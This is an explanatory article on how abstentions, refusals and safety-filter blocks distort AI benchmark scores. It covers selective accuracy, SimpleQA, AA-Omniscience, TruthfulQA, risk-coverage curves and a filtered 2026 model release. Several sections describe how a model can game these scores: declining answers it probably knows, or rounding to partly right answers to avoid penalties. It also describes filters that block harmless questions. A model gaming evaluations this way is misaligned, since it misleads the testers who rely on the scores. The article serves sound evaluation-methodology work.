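# How selective answering can hide capability and risk in AI model evaluations

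## What counts as not answering, and why does a score depend on it?

Selective answering occurs when an AI model answers some questions in a test and leaves others unanswered. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test large language models (AI systems that produce text, such as chatbots) with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks and a way to grade the replies. The usual score is the share of questions that the model gets right. To compute it, a tester has to decide whether to count questions without a gradable answer as failures, leave them out, or estimate how the model would have done on them. This choice can change which of two models scores higher, because models seldom skip questions at random. They tend to skip questions that are hard for them or whose subject looks dangerous.

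### Kinds of non-answer

Researchers disagree on what to call these cases. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, whether the model lacks the knowledge or objects to the request. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, covers only uncertainty and excludes refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. The narrower definition is more useful for interpreting scores, because the reason a model did not answer can be evidence of what its answer would have been. Here, a non-answer is any case in which the tested model gives no gradable answer. An abstention is a non-answer in which the model says it does not know or is not sure. A refusal is one in which the model declines because it judges the request inappropriate or harmful.

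Wen and colleagues trace non-answers to the query, to the model's knowledge, or to human values, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" has no single answer, because more than one film has that title. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" asks about a novel that does not exist. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock may go against human values. The first two call for the model to abstain, and the third calls for it to refuse. *AbstentionBench* divides the uncertain cases further, into unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. In one of its examples, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. Abstaining is the correct reply to such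 questions, and a tester should mark it as a success. Scoring an abstention is difficult when the question does have a right answer.

A filter block comes from a separate classifier, not the tested model. The classifier is a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, and it stops the request or the reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developer documentation for Claude models, lists five categories of block: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general remainder. According to the documentation, harmless work can also trigger the classifier in four of the five. A developer can set up a fallback, in which a second model answers in place of the blocked one. The response includes the name of the model that produced it, and a tester who overlooks the name credits the tested model with another model's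 work. After one fallback, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour, so the tested model never receives them.

Logs do not always distinguish these causes. Anthropic's billing guide for the fallback feature notes that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals carry the same stop reason, "refusal". *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, says that a refused task typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". The software can instead raise an error at each refusal, but only if the tester turns that option on.

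Evasive replies are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for replies in which a model protests that it cannot answer and then offers a guess. *MARO* (2026), a study of question-answering systems for Korean policy reports, shows how much results depend on how such hedges are counted. In one run with ten unanswerable questions, a system under a strict instruction to refuse gave ten clean refusals, but it also refused 18 of 90 questions that it could have answered. Another system gave no clean refusals to the unanswerable questions, and most of its replies were hedges. That system appears to have abstained correctly if hedges count as abstentions, but to have answered confidently without support if they count as answers. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, avoids forcing that choice. It labels each reply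 as an attempted answer or as one of three kinds of refusal, and separately flags replies that mix the two.

Some output is unreadable because it becomes repetitive, breaks off, or doesn't follow the required format. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) include these invalid outputs in the denominator of every rate but not in the numerator, so they count neither as abstentions nor as harmful answers. Dropping them from the denominator as well would raise both rates.

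Even with good definitions, labelling errors are fairly common. The language model that labels replies in *AbstentionBench* was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. In *MARO*, a judge model's abstention label matched the human verdict on only 45 of 80 replies to unanswerable questions, while a set of fixed rules matched it on 67. The count of non-answers is therefore an estimate, and not knowing what the missing answers would have been adds further uncertainty.

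### Whether abstention and refusal are one behaviour

The response "I can't help with that" may reflect a lack of knowledge or an objection to the request. If one internal process produced both kinds of response, a tester might use a model's behavior when it guesses despite uncertainty to predict what it would do without its objections. Several research groups examined this in 2026 by comparing a model's average internal activity on prompts it should decline with its average activity on similar prompts it should answer. The difference between these averages is a direction in the space of possible activity. The cosine between two such directions measures how similar they are, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated.

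The results at first seem to conflict. In *Two Refusals or One?*, a 2026 workshop paper, Aaliyan found almost no overlap between the directions for safety refusal and abstention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a mean cosine of 0.049 and a maximum of 0.183 across layers. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models at the layer where the directions agreed best, using 213 sets of four prompts matched in topic and format. They propose that the model first commits to declining and that later layers specify the grounds. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge-based ones with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge-based refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above chance.

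The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap. Son and colleagues drew their topics from areas such as personal data and cybersecurity abuse, so even a question about a fictional person's phone number may trigger caution as well as a response to missing information. Itai and colleagues found that directions computed from closely matched prompts changed a model's behaviour more than directions from unrelated collections did, which also suggests that prompt construction matters. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They found distinct directions across eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, but all of these directions acted as a single shared control over how readily the model declines. Lim and colleagues likewise conclude that abstention and refusal are distinct but not independent.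 The best reading is that models have a partly shared tendency to withhold answers, with separate grounds for doing so. Most of this evidence comes from open models of roughly 3 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, but it still gives testers good reason to count abstentions and refusals separately.

### Coverage and two kinds of accuracy

The option not to answer is much older than language models. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on pattern recognition, in which a classifier may reject an input instead of assigning it to a class. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives an optimum rule for rejection and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. Chow's solutions assume that the underlying probabilities are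 known. El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped that assumption and introduced the terms the field now uses.

In their framework, a selective classifier is a pair of functions, *f* and *g*. The function *f* makes the prediction, and *g* gives the probability that the classifier will accept an input and reveal its prediction. Coverage is the average value of *g*. Risk is the average loss on accepted inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate among answered questions, and selective accuracy is 1 minus risk.

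For a test the same quantities come from counting. Let a test have *N* questions, of which the model answers *n* and gets *c* right. Coverage is *n/N*, selective accuracy is *c/n*, and overall accuracy, which counts every non-answer as a failure, is *c/N*. Since *n* cancels,

overall accuracy = *c/N* = (*n/N*) × (*c/n*) = coverage × selective accuracy.

The share of all questions a model answers correctly is its selective accuracy (its accuracy on the questions it answers) multiplied by its coverage (the share of questions it answers). A model can raise its selective accuracy by answering fewer questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a classifier trivially achieves zero risk if it rejects every input.

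Suppose a test has 60 easy and 40 hard questions. Model A answers all 100, while Model B answers all the easy ones but only 10 of the hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, right / answered | 54 / 60 (90%) | 51 / 60 (85%) |
| Hard questions, right / answered | 16 / 40 (40%) | 3 / 10 (30%) |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Selective accuracy | 70% | 77% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 54% |

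Model B does worse than Model A on both easy and hard questions, yet its selective accuracy is seven points higher because hard questions make up only 14% of the answers it gave, compared with 40% of A's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Overall accuracy puts A ahead, but it assumes that B would have failed every question it skipped. If B had been required to answer those 30 questions and had got a fraction *u* of them right, its accuracy on the full test would have been 0.54 + 0.30*u*. Overall accuracy sets *u* to 0. Selective accuracy sets *u* to 0.77, which assumes that the skipped questions were no harder for B than those it answered. Neither value comes from data on the skipped questions.

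### Rubin's patterns of missing data

Statisticians faced the same difficulty with surveys and measurements. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that makes data go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three patterns, which Stef van Buuren's textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains with a weighing scale. If the battery runs out, readings are lost by chance and are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on a soft surface, and the analyst knows which surface was used for each weighing, the readings are missing at random. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the gaps depend on the unrecorded weights, and the readings are missing not at random.

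In the two-model example, answers would be missing completely at random if B had attempted all 100 questions and a network fault had then randomly deleted 30 of its replies. The remaining replies would be a fair sample, and selective accuracy would on average equal accuracy on the full test. But all the missing answers in the table belong to hard questions, which practically rules out random deletion.

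The skipped answers could still be missing at random. That requires the ten hard questions B answered to be typical of all 40 hard questions, so that difficulty, which the tester can observe, fully explains the link between skipping and correctness. Model B's 30% success rate on hard questions would then apply to the skipped ones too, and reweighting by difficulty would put its accuracy on the full test at 63%.

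Now suppose that B answered only the ten hard questions on which it was most confident, and that its confidence was justified. Forced to answer the other 30, it might get only three right, which would bring its score to 57%. Or suppose that a filter caused the gaps by blocking expert questions in a field where B is strong. Without the filter, B might have got 18 of the 30 right, scoring 72% and beating A. In both cases the answers are missing not at random, which is also called informative missingness. The observed results are the same under all of these explanations, so a tester cannot tell from the scores which one is correct.

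Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's 1976 paper did not contain the term "missing completely at random", and that later authors have used "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's definition requires the condition to hold only for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, whereas most later writers require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred.

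The other detail is which features the tester takes into account. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) applies Rubin's framework to models that abstain. It proves that predictions are missing at random whenever the test data are independent of the training data, because a classifier has no access to the answer key when it abstains. But this result holds among inputs that are identical in full, so it gives no such guarantee to a tester who knows only that a question is "hard". The method also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of question has some chance of being answered. If B had skipped all 40 hard questions, the tester would have no success rate on hard questions to apply to the skipped ones.

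### Three quantities a tester may want

The right way to treat a non-answer depends on what the tester wants to know. One example is a question about laboratory methods that a biology filter blocks.

If a tester wants to know what users receive, the non-answer to the laboratory question counts as a result. Overall accuracy is a reasonable summary if a non-answer is as useless as a wrong answer, but a wrong answer is often worse because it can mislead. For example, if model A gives 70 right and 30 wrong answers, and model B gives 54 right answers, 16 wrong answers and 30 non-answers, users are better off with B once a wrong answer does more than about 1.14 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a fallback model answered the laboratory question, its answer counts, and the score then describes the whole service.

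A tester measuring capability instead wants forced-answer accuracy, the accuracy the model would have if it had to answer every question, and treats a blocked question as missing data. Choe and colleagues call this quantity the counterfactual score. They give the example of a company whose free image classifier withholds some predictions that the paid version reveals. A customer deciding whether to pay needs to know how good the hidden predictions are. Forced-answer accuracy also matters wherever someone may later lift the restriction or use the withheld output as a backup. The forced answer is the model's best guess if it abstained, a willing attempt if it refused, and the reply it would have given with the filter off if a filter blocked it. Questions with no right answer should be left out of the calculation because a forced answer has no meaning for them.

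A tester concerned with safety may want to measure harm per request, the chance that a request leads to a harmful answer. Non-answers count as harmless, so harm per request is again the share of requests the model answers times the share of those answers that are harmful. If a model answers 50 of 1,000 dangerous requests and 40 of the answers are harmful, harm per request is 4%, although 80% of its answers are harmful. The blocked laboratory question correctly counts as harmless in this measure, which covers the service with its filter on, but that result doesn't show what the model would have written without the filter.

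## How can scores based on answered questions mislead or be gamed?

A model that can decline questions controls its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and most published scores change with coverage. One way to measure the incentive to decline is to calculate each score's break-even chance, which is how likely an answer has to be right before giving it improves the model's expected score. If the break-even chance is high, a model scores better by withholding answers that are probably right.

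The table applies this to overall accuracy, selective accuracy and the scores of two tests of factual recall. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced the other test in *AA-Omniscience*. In the formulas, *c* is the number of right answers, *i* the number of wrong ones, *p* the number of partly right ones (a grade only AA-Omniscience has), *a* the number of non-answers and *N* the number of questions.

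| Score | Formula | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | *c/N* | 0 |
| Selective accuracy | *c/(c+i)* | the model's current selective accuracy |
| SimpleQA F-score | 2*c*/(2*c*+2*i*+*a*) | half the model's current F-score |
| AA-Omniscience index | 100(*c*−*i*)/*N* | 50% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate (lower is better) | *i/(p+i+a)* | answering never pays |

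Selective accuracy gives a model the clearest incentive to withhold answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Withholding an answer that had a 60% chance of being right raises its expected score, because 60% is below its average. This raises the average of the remaining answers, so more of them fall below it, and the model can keep withholding answers until it answers only the question it is most sure of.

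Scoring only attempted questions can change which model ranks higher. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer, and includes a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and got 38.2% of the total right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% and got 28.9% of the total right. On attempted questions alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher, with 44.5% compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o.

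The F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and selective accuracy, which simplifies to the formula in the table. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. Wei and colleagues point out that a model that gets 80% of its attempts right can match that score with only 19% of all questions right. It would answer about 24% of the test.

The F-score penalizes a model for declining almost every question, since one right answer and thousands of non-answers give a score close to zero. But Wei and colleagues, crediting Adam Kalai, acknowledge that it rewards guessing whenever a model is at least 50% sure. The threshold is actually lower. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator, so it raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%,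 so a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right would have raised its score on average.

For weak models, the bar for guessing is so low that nearly any guess raises their expected F-score, yet a model with fewer right answers can still score higher. Claude 3 Sonnet skipped 75% of the questions, got 5.7% of the total right and had an F-score of 9.2%. GPT-4o mini skipped fewer than 1%, got 8.6% right and had an F-score of 8.6%. This ranking is defensible because GPT-4o mini answered 90.5% of the questions wrongly, compared with 19.3% for Claude 3 Sonnet. But a reader who treats the F-score as a measure of knowledge will wrongly conclude that Claude 3 Sonnet knew more of the answers.

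### The AA-Omniscience index and hallucination rate

Wei and colleagues suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative, and the AA-Omniscience index applies one. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and models are prompted to answer only if confident. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and any other response scores zero. Withholding an answer that is more likely wrong than right therefore raises the index on average, as its designers intended.

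The index can rank a model far above others that answer more questions correctly. When the test came out, GPT-5 (at high effort) and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with 4.8 because it gave fewer wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, but its published rates imply an index of about −6, compared with about −10 for GPT-5, which got more than twice as many right.

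Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would have scored exactly zero and come fourth. They reply that such behaviour is rare in practice, since the two lowest attempt rates they saw were 42% and 65%. But this describes the models of 2025. The scoring still allows a model to rank highly by abstaining, and later results suggest that such behaviour is no longer rare.

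Those results come from the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis publishes beside the index. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The next two were 12% and 13%. With so few wrong answers, MiniCPM5-1B could have reached an attempt rate of 42% only by getting about 41% of the questions right, unless it gave many partly right answers. No model got that many right when the test came out. A model of that size almost certainly got its low rate by declining nearly every question.

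In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and renamed the index "Net Score". On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (at high effort) have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on Net Score with 67 and on accuracy with 79%. Those two figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate is many times higher than LFM3-1.7B's. A model that answered nothing would have a Net Score of zero, which is no longer near the top of the index, but it would still have a perfect hallucination rate.

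Once a model has made any mistakes, answering a question it certainly knows gives it a higher hallucination rate than withholding the answer, as the last row of the table shows. Withholding a right answer leaves *i* unchanged but increases the denominator, so the rate falls. Withholding a wrong answer also lowers the rate, because it reduces *i*.

A comparison of two Claude models shows both effects. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions and had an accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%, but the two models had the same index score. (The firm ran Fable 5.1 with a fallback for requests that a safety filter flagged.) Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly shows that Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers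 to 23.8% of all questions and Fable 5 to 22.0%. Right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the index did not change.

The nine-point rise in the hallucination rate therefore overstates the change. About five of the nine points come from additional wrong answers. The other four come from a smaller denominator, because Fable 5.1 missed fewer questions. If it had withheld right answers to a further 10% of the test, its hallucination rate would have dropped from 72.6% to about 56% with the same number of wrong answers.

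A model can also avoid the penalty for wrong answers by giving partly right ones. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, the correct heating value of a type of coke is 24.8 million Btu per ton, and "25" counts as partly right. That answer earns no points, but it is not penalized and counts as a non-hallucination. A model that is unsure of the last digit can therefore round its answer to avoid lowering both scores with a precise but wrong one.

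### Silence that passes for accuracy or truthfulness

Multiple-choice tests with an option to abstain have the same problem. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with another wrong option in its place. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering". ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy among non-abstaining replies, 0.540, while the other seven models ranged from 0.261 to 0.379. But Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions that listed the right answer.

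Calculations from the published rates show that, with these abstentions, Astra picked the right answer to about 34% of the answerable questions. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost never abstained, did so for about 58%, yet its accuracy among non-abstaining replies was only 0.291. That score is lower partly because its denominator pools both versions of each question. In the version with no right option, any choice counts as wrong, so a model that never abstains cannot score above 0.5 even if it gets every answerable question right.

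Astra was careful, since roughly nine in ten of its attempts at answerable questions were right, but whether a right answer was available had little effect on how often it abstained. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised its abstention rate only from 63.0% to 74.1%, and the average rise across the eight models was about five points. Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some abstentions may be due to flawed questions.

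In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests. OpenAI calls all of these refusals, although many were abstentions. In a test on facts about real people, the two Claude models had extremely low hallucination rates, but OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers. OpenAI turned off web browsing for these tests and notes that current models do very well on such questions when they can search.

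On SimpleQA, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, even though o3 attempted nearly every question. The similar ratios are weak evidence of equal knowledge. In the test with questions about people, the Claude models often answered when the subject was famous, such as King Constantine II of Greece. If they were as selective on SimpleQA and only matched o3's ratio, o3 would probably have done better on the questions that all three answered.

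A score for truthfulness can reward silence even more directly. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* from 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answers "No comment" gets a perfect score. To guard against this, they also judge whether each answer is informative. Their best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of the questions both truthfully and informatively. A human participant reached 94% and 87%.

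Reporting the truthfulness score alone can therefore make a more useful model look less honest. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with *DoLa*, a method that picks each next word by comparing the predictions of a model's later and earlier layers. They tested it on LLaMA-33B against contrastive decoding, an older method that compares a large model's predictions with a small one's.

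| LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA | Unmodified | Contrastive decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 62.5% | 81.5% | 56.4% |
| Informative | 69.0% | 45.0% | 92.4% |
| "I have no comment" | 38.1% | 62.7% | 8.2% |
| Truthful and informative | 31.7% | 36.7% | 49.1% |

DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 17 points, but it lowered the model's score for truthfulness alone because the model answered more often and so made more false statements. Contrastive decoding greatly improved the truthfulness score. When asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, the unmodified model declined to comment and got full marks for truthfulness, while the model with DoLa replied that red shoes make it harder to hide and got none. Still, among informative answers, the truthful share rose from 46% to 53% with DoLa.

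The joint figure for contrastive decoding is probably too high. It equals the product of the two rates above it, 81.5% and 45.0%, but that product gives the share of replies that are both truthful and informative only if the two properties are independent. On this test they are strongly negatively correlated, because "no comment" is by definition truthful and uninformative. The joint figures in the other two columns are lower than the products of their rates. If nearly every uninformative reply was truthful, as it was for the unmodified model, the true joint figure is close to 27%, which is below the unmodified model's.

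Excluding non-answers is sometimes the right correction. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, examined a bias test that asks which of two people a description fits, with "unknown" as a third option. In half of the questions, the context gives the answer, and the usual score counts how often a model picks the stereotyped person anyway. One small model, trained on the outputs of a larger one, appeared to improve on this score by 20 points. But it now chose a person in only 60% of these questions, down from 99%, and the score counted each "unknown" as a stereotype avoided. When it did choose a person, the improvement was less than five points, and its accuracy had fallen by a third. Rath recommends reporting the share of answers other than "unknown" beside every such score.

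### Areas under the risk-coverage curve

The scores so far describe a model at a single level of coverage. If a model attaches a confidence to every answer, a tester can vary the threshold for accepting answers and plot the error rate at each level of coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes this risk-coverage curve as a common way to assess selective classifiers. The area under the curve, or AURC, averages the error rate among answered questions over all levels of coverage, so picking a favorable level cannot improve it. A lower AURC is better.

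The weakness of AURC is that it gives enormous weight to confident mistakes. Rank *N* answers from the most to the least confident. AURC is then the average, over every *k* from 1 to *N*, of the number of errors among the first *k* answers divided by *k*. An error at rank *j* enters every term from *k* = *j* onwards, so it adds

(1/*N*) × (1/*j* + 1/(*j*+1) + … + 1/*N*).

With 1,000 answers, an unlucky error at the top of the ranking adds 0.0075 to the score, about eleven times as much as an error at rank 500, which adds 0.0007.

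*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) traces counterintuitive AURC rankings to exactly this kind of high-confidence failure and proposes a repair. It divides the number of errors among the accepted answers by *N* instead of by *k*, which gives the chance that the model both answers and errs. The area under this new curve, AUGRC, lies between 0 and 1/2. In the example with 1,000 answers, an error at the top now counts about twice as much as an error at rank 500. The new area also has a simple formula:

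AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is the model's accuracy when it answers every question, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When AUROC is 0.5, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and the area is ½(1 − acc).

AUGRC therefore combines a model's knowledge with its judgement about when to answer. A model with 90% accuracy and confidence that is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones scores 0.050. A model with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.8 scores 0.087, which is worse, although it is much better at identifying its own mistakes. Testers who want to measure that skill have to report AUROC separately.

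A more serious limit of both areas is that calculating them requires an answer and a confidence for every question, including those the model would otherwise decline to answer. When a chatbot says only that it doesn't know, it provides neither, so the tester can plot only one point, not a whole curve.

### Gains that miss some groups

A curve for the whole test can rise steadily while performance on part of the test gets worse. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five image and text datasets on which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

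Jones and colleagues let each model abstain on its least confident predictions and tracked accuracy by group. As coverage fell, average accuracy rose in all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst group did not always rise. In a task about hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell because the model was most confident where it was wrong. In three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others. In the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, all groups improved, but unequally. When average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20.

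Part of such a gap might come from the arithmetic of answering fewer questions. To check, Jones and colleagues kept the numbers of right and wrong predictions at each threshold the same but distributed them at random, without regard to group. The worst group did substantially better under this artificial rule than under the model's own confidence, so abstaining by confidence favoured groups that were already doing well. Jones and colleagues explain this mathematically by showing that, for models whose confidence follows a fairly regular pattern, the effect of abstaining on a group depends on how accurate the model was on that group before it abstained.

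That suggested training models to be about equally accurate across groups before letting them abstain. When Jones and colleagues did this with a method called group DRO, abstention improved accuracy in every group. The method requires group labels for the training examples, which developers often lack.

The classifiers in these experiments are much simpler than today's language models, but the topic figures from the OpenAI exercise are similarly uneven. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 33% of history questions and 81% of music questions. It answered only 25% of the remaining music questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 declined 62% of the music questions and answered 50% of the rest correctly. An average over topics hides how much of each model's score comes from the topics where it answered more questions.

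### Comparison at equal coverage

If a model can improve its score just by answering fewer questions, one remedy is to compare models when they answer equally often. Huang (2026) recommends this in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, and warns that a method with fewer errors per question may simply have answered fewer of them.

A model that skips some questions will usually give fewer wrong answers, even if it chooses which to skip at random. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the facts that a question requires, rate their confidence in each and abstain if the average was below 0.90. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and selective accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.7%, with the models answering 87.6% of the questions. Skipping the same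 number at random would have cut wrong answers to about 11.5%, which is close to two-fifths of the reduction. The rest came from the models skipping questions they were more likely to get wrong, though about 69% of the abstentions replaced answers that would have been right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical models in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. One answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and the other answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gets fewer questions wrong (0.05% of all questions against 8%), but the second gets more right (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. The paper's procedure is to adjust one model's confidence threshold until both models answer the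 same share of questions, and then compare their error rates.

When both methods start from the same model, Zhang and colleagues can also separate the reasons for a lower error rate. Let *r*₀ be the error rate when the original model answers everything and *C* the coverage. The error rate among answered questions is then

*r* = *r*₀/*C* − *G*(answering) − ((1 − *C*)/*C*) × *G*(distinguishing).

The second term is the net number of answers that the method corrected, as a share of the questions answered. *G*(distinguishing) is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. Take a model with a 30% error rate that now answers 70% of the questions and has learned nothing new. If it withholds answers at random, 30% of those answers would have been wrong, and the error rate stays at 30%. If 60% of them would have been wrong, the error rate falls to 17%.

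This breakdown changed the interpretation of results from TruthRL, a popular method that trains a model to abstain by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and giving abstentions a score of zero. When both answered the same share of questions, the TruthRL model made fewer errors than the original model with a simple confidence threshold. But when Zhang and colleagues used a stronger measure of confidence, the threshold picked out mistakes as well as TruthRL did. On average, 84.6% of the answers it withheld were wrong, against 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL's remaining lead came from better answers. Training a model purely for accuracy and adding a threshold afterwards gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, although it did better in only 17 of 27 individual comparisons.

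The comparison was fair because the methods shared a starting model, a set of questions and a purpose, and the tester could adjust the threshold for answering in at least one of them. It tested how well each method chose which questions to skip. Commercial chatbots seldom meet these conditions. A tester who sees only their replies has no threshold to adjust, and prompting is an unreliable way to change how often they answer. Even retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstention barely changed its coverage.

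Two models with equal coverage have also answered the same number of questions, but they may have answered quite different ones. Suppose a test has 30 biology questions, 30 hard physics questions and 40 general ones. Model C abstains on the physics questions. Model D would attempt everything, but a filter blocks the biology questions. Both models answer 70 questions, but only the 40 general ones are the same.

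| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (30) | 24 right | blocked; would get 27 right |
| Physics (30) | abstains; would get 6 right | 12 right |
| General (40) | 36 right | 36 right |
| Coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Selective accuracy | 86% | 69% |
| Forced-answer accuracy | 66% | 75% |

C scores 17 points higher than D at equal coverage, but D knows at least as much in every subject and would score nine points higher on the full test. C leads because it left out its worst subject, while the filter removed one of D's best. C's lead correctly describes what users receive, but it is wrong as a comparison of capability, and adjusting the overall coverage will not fix that.

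Comparing the models only on questions that both answered removes the mismatch, but the result then applies only to those questions. C and D tie at 90% on the 40 general questions, and the comparison excludes the 60 questions on which D is stronger.

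## What happened to benchmark results when a safety filter blocked questions?

Claude Fable 5 closely resembles Model D, the hypothetical model whose filter blocked its biology questions. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters on several subjects, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with some of those filters lifted. Both forms have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so the release was a natural experiment in how filters affect test scores. However, most outside testers could use only Fable 5, and nearly all the unfiltered results come from Anthropic.

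### From a flagged request to a score

Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. (A further safeguard, on AI development, at first worked differently.) Anthropic tuned the classifiers to err on the side of blocking so it could release the model sooner, and it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. In the first days, even basic questions could trigger the classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" and getting an answer from Opus 4.8.

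Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that flagged requests were handled differently depending on how they reached the model. In the apps, Opus 4.8 answered, and a notice identified it as the model answering. The API, which most testers' programs use, refused the request and returned a code for its subject, unless the tester had opted in to a fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software for programming, switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event, so the switch was not visible in the answer itself.

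These arrangements can easily mislead an automated test. According to Anthropic's documentation, a refused API request returns a successful but empty response, so a program that checks only for errors will log it as completed. A block can also come after the model has written part of its reply. If the tester is streaming the reply (receiving the text piece by piece), the fallback model continues from the partial text. Otherwise, it starts over. The answer to the same question can therefore come from one model or two, depending on the streaming setting, which is unrelated to either model's ability.

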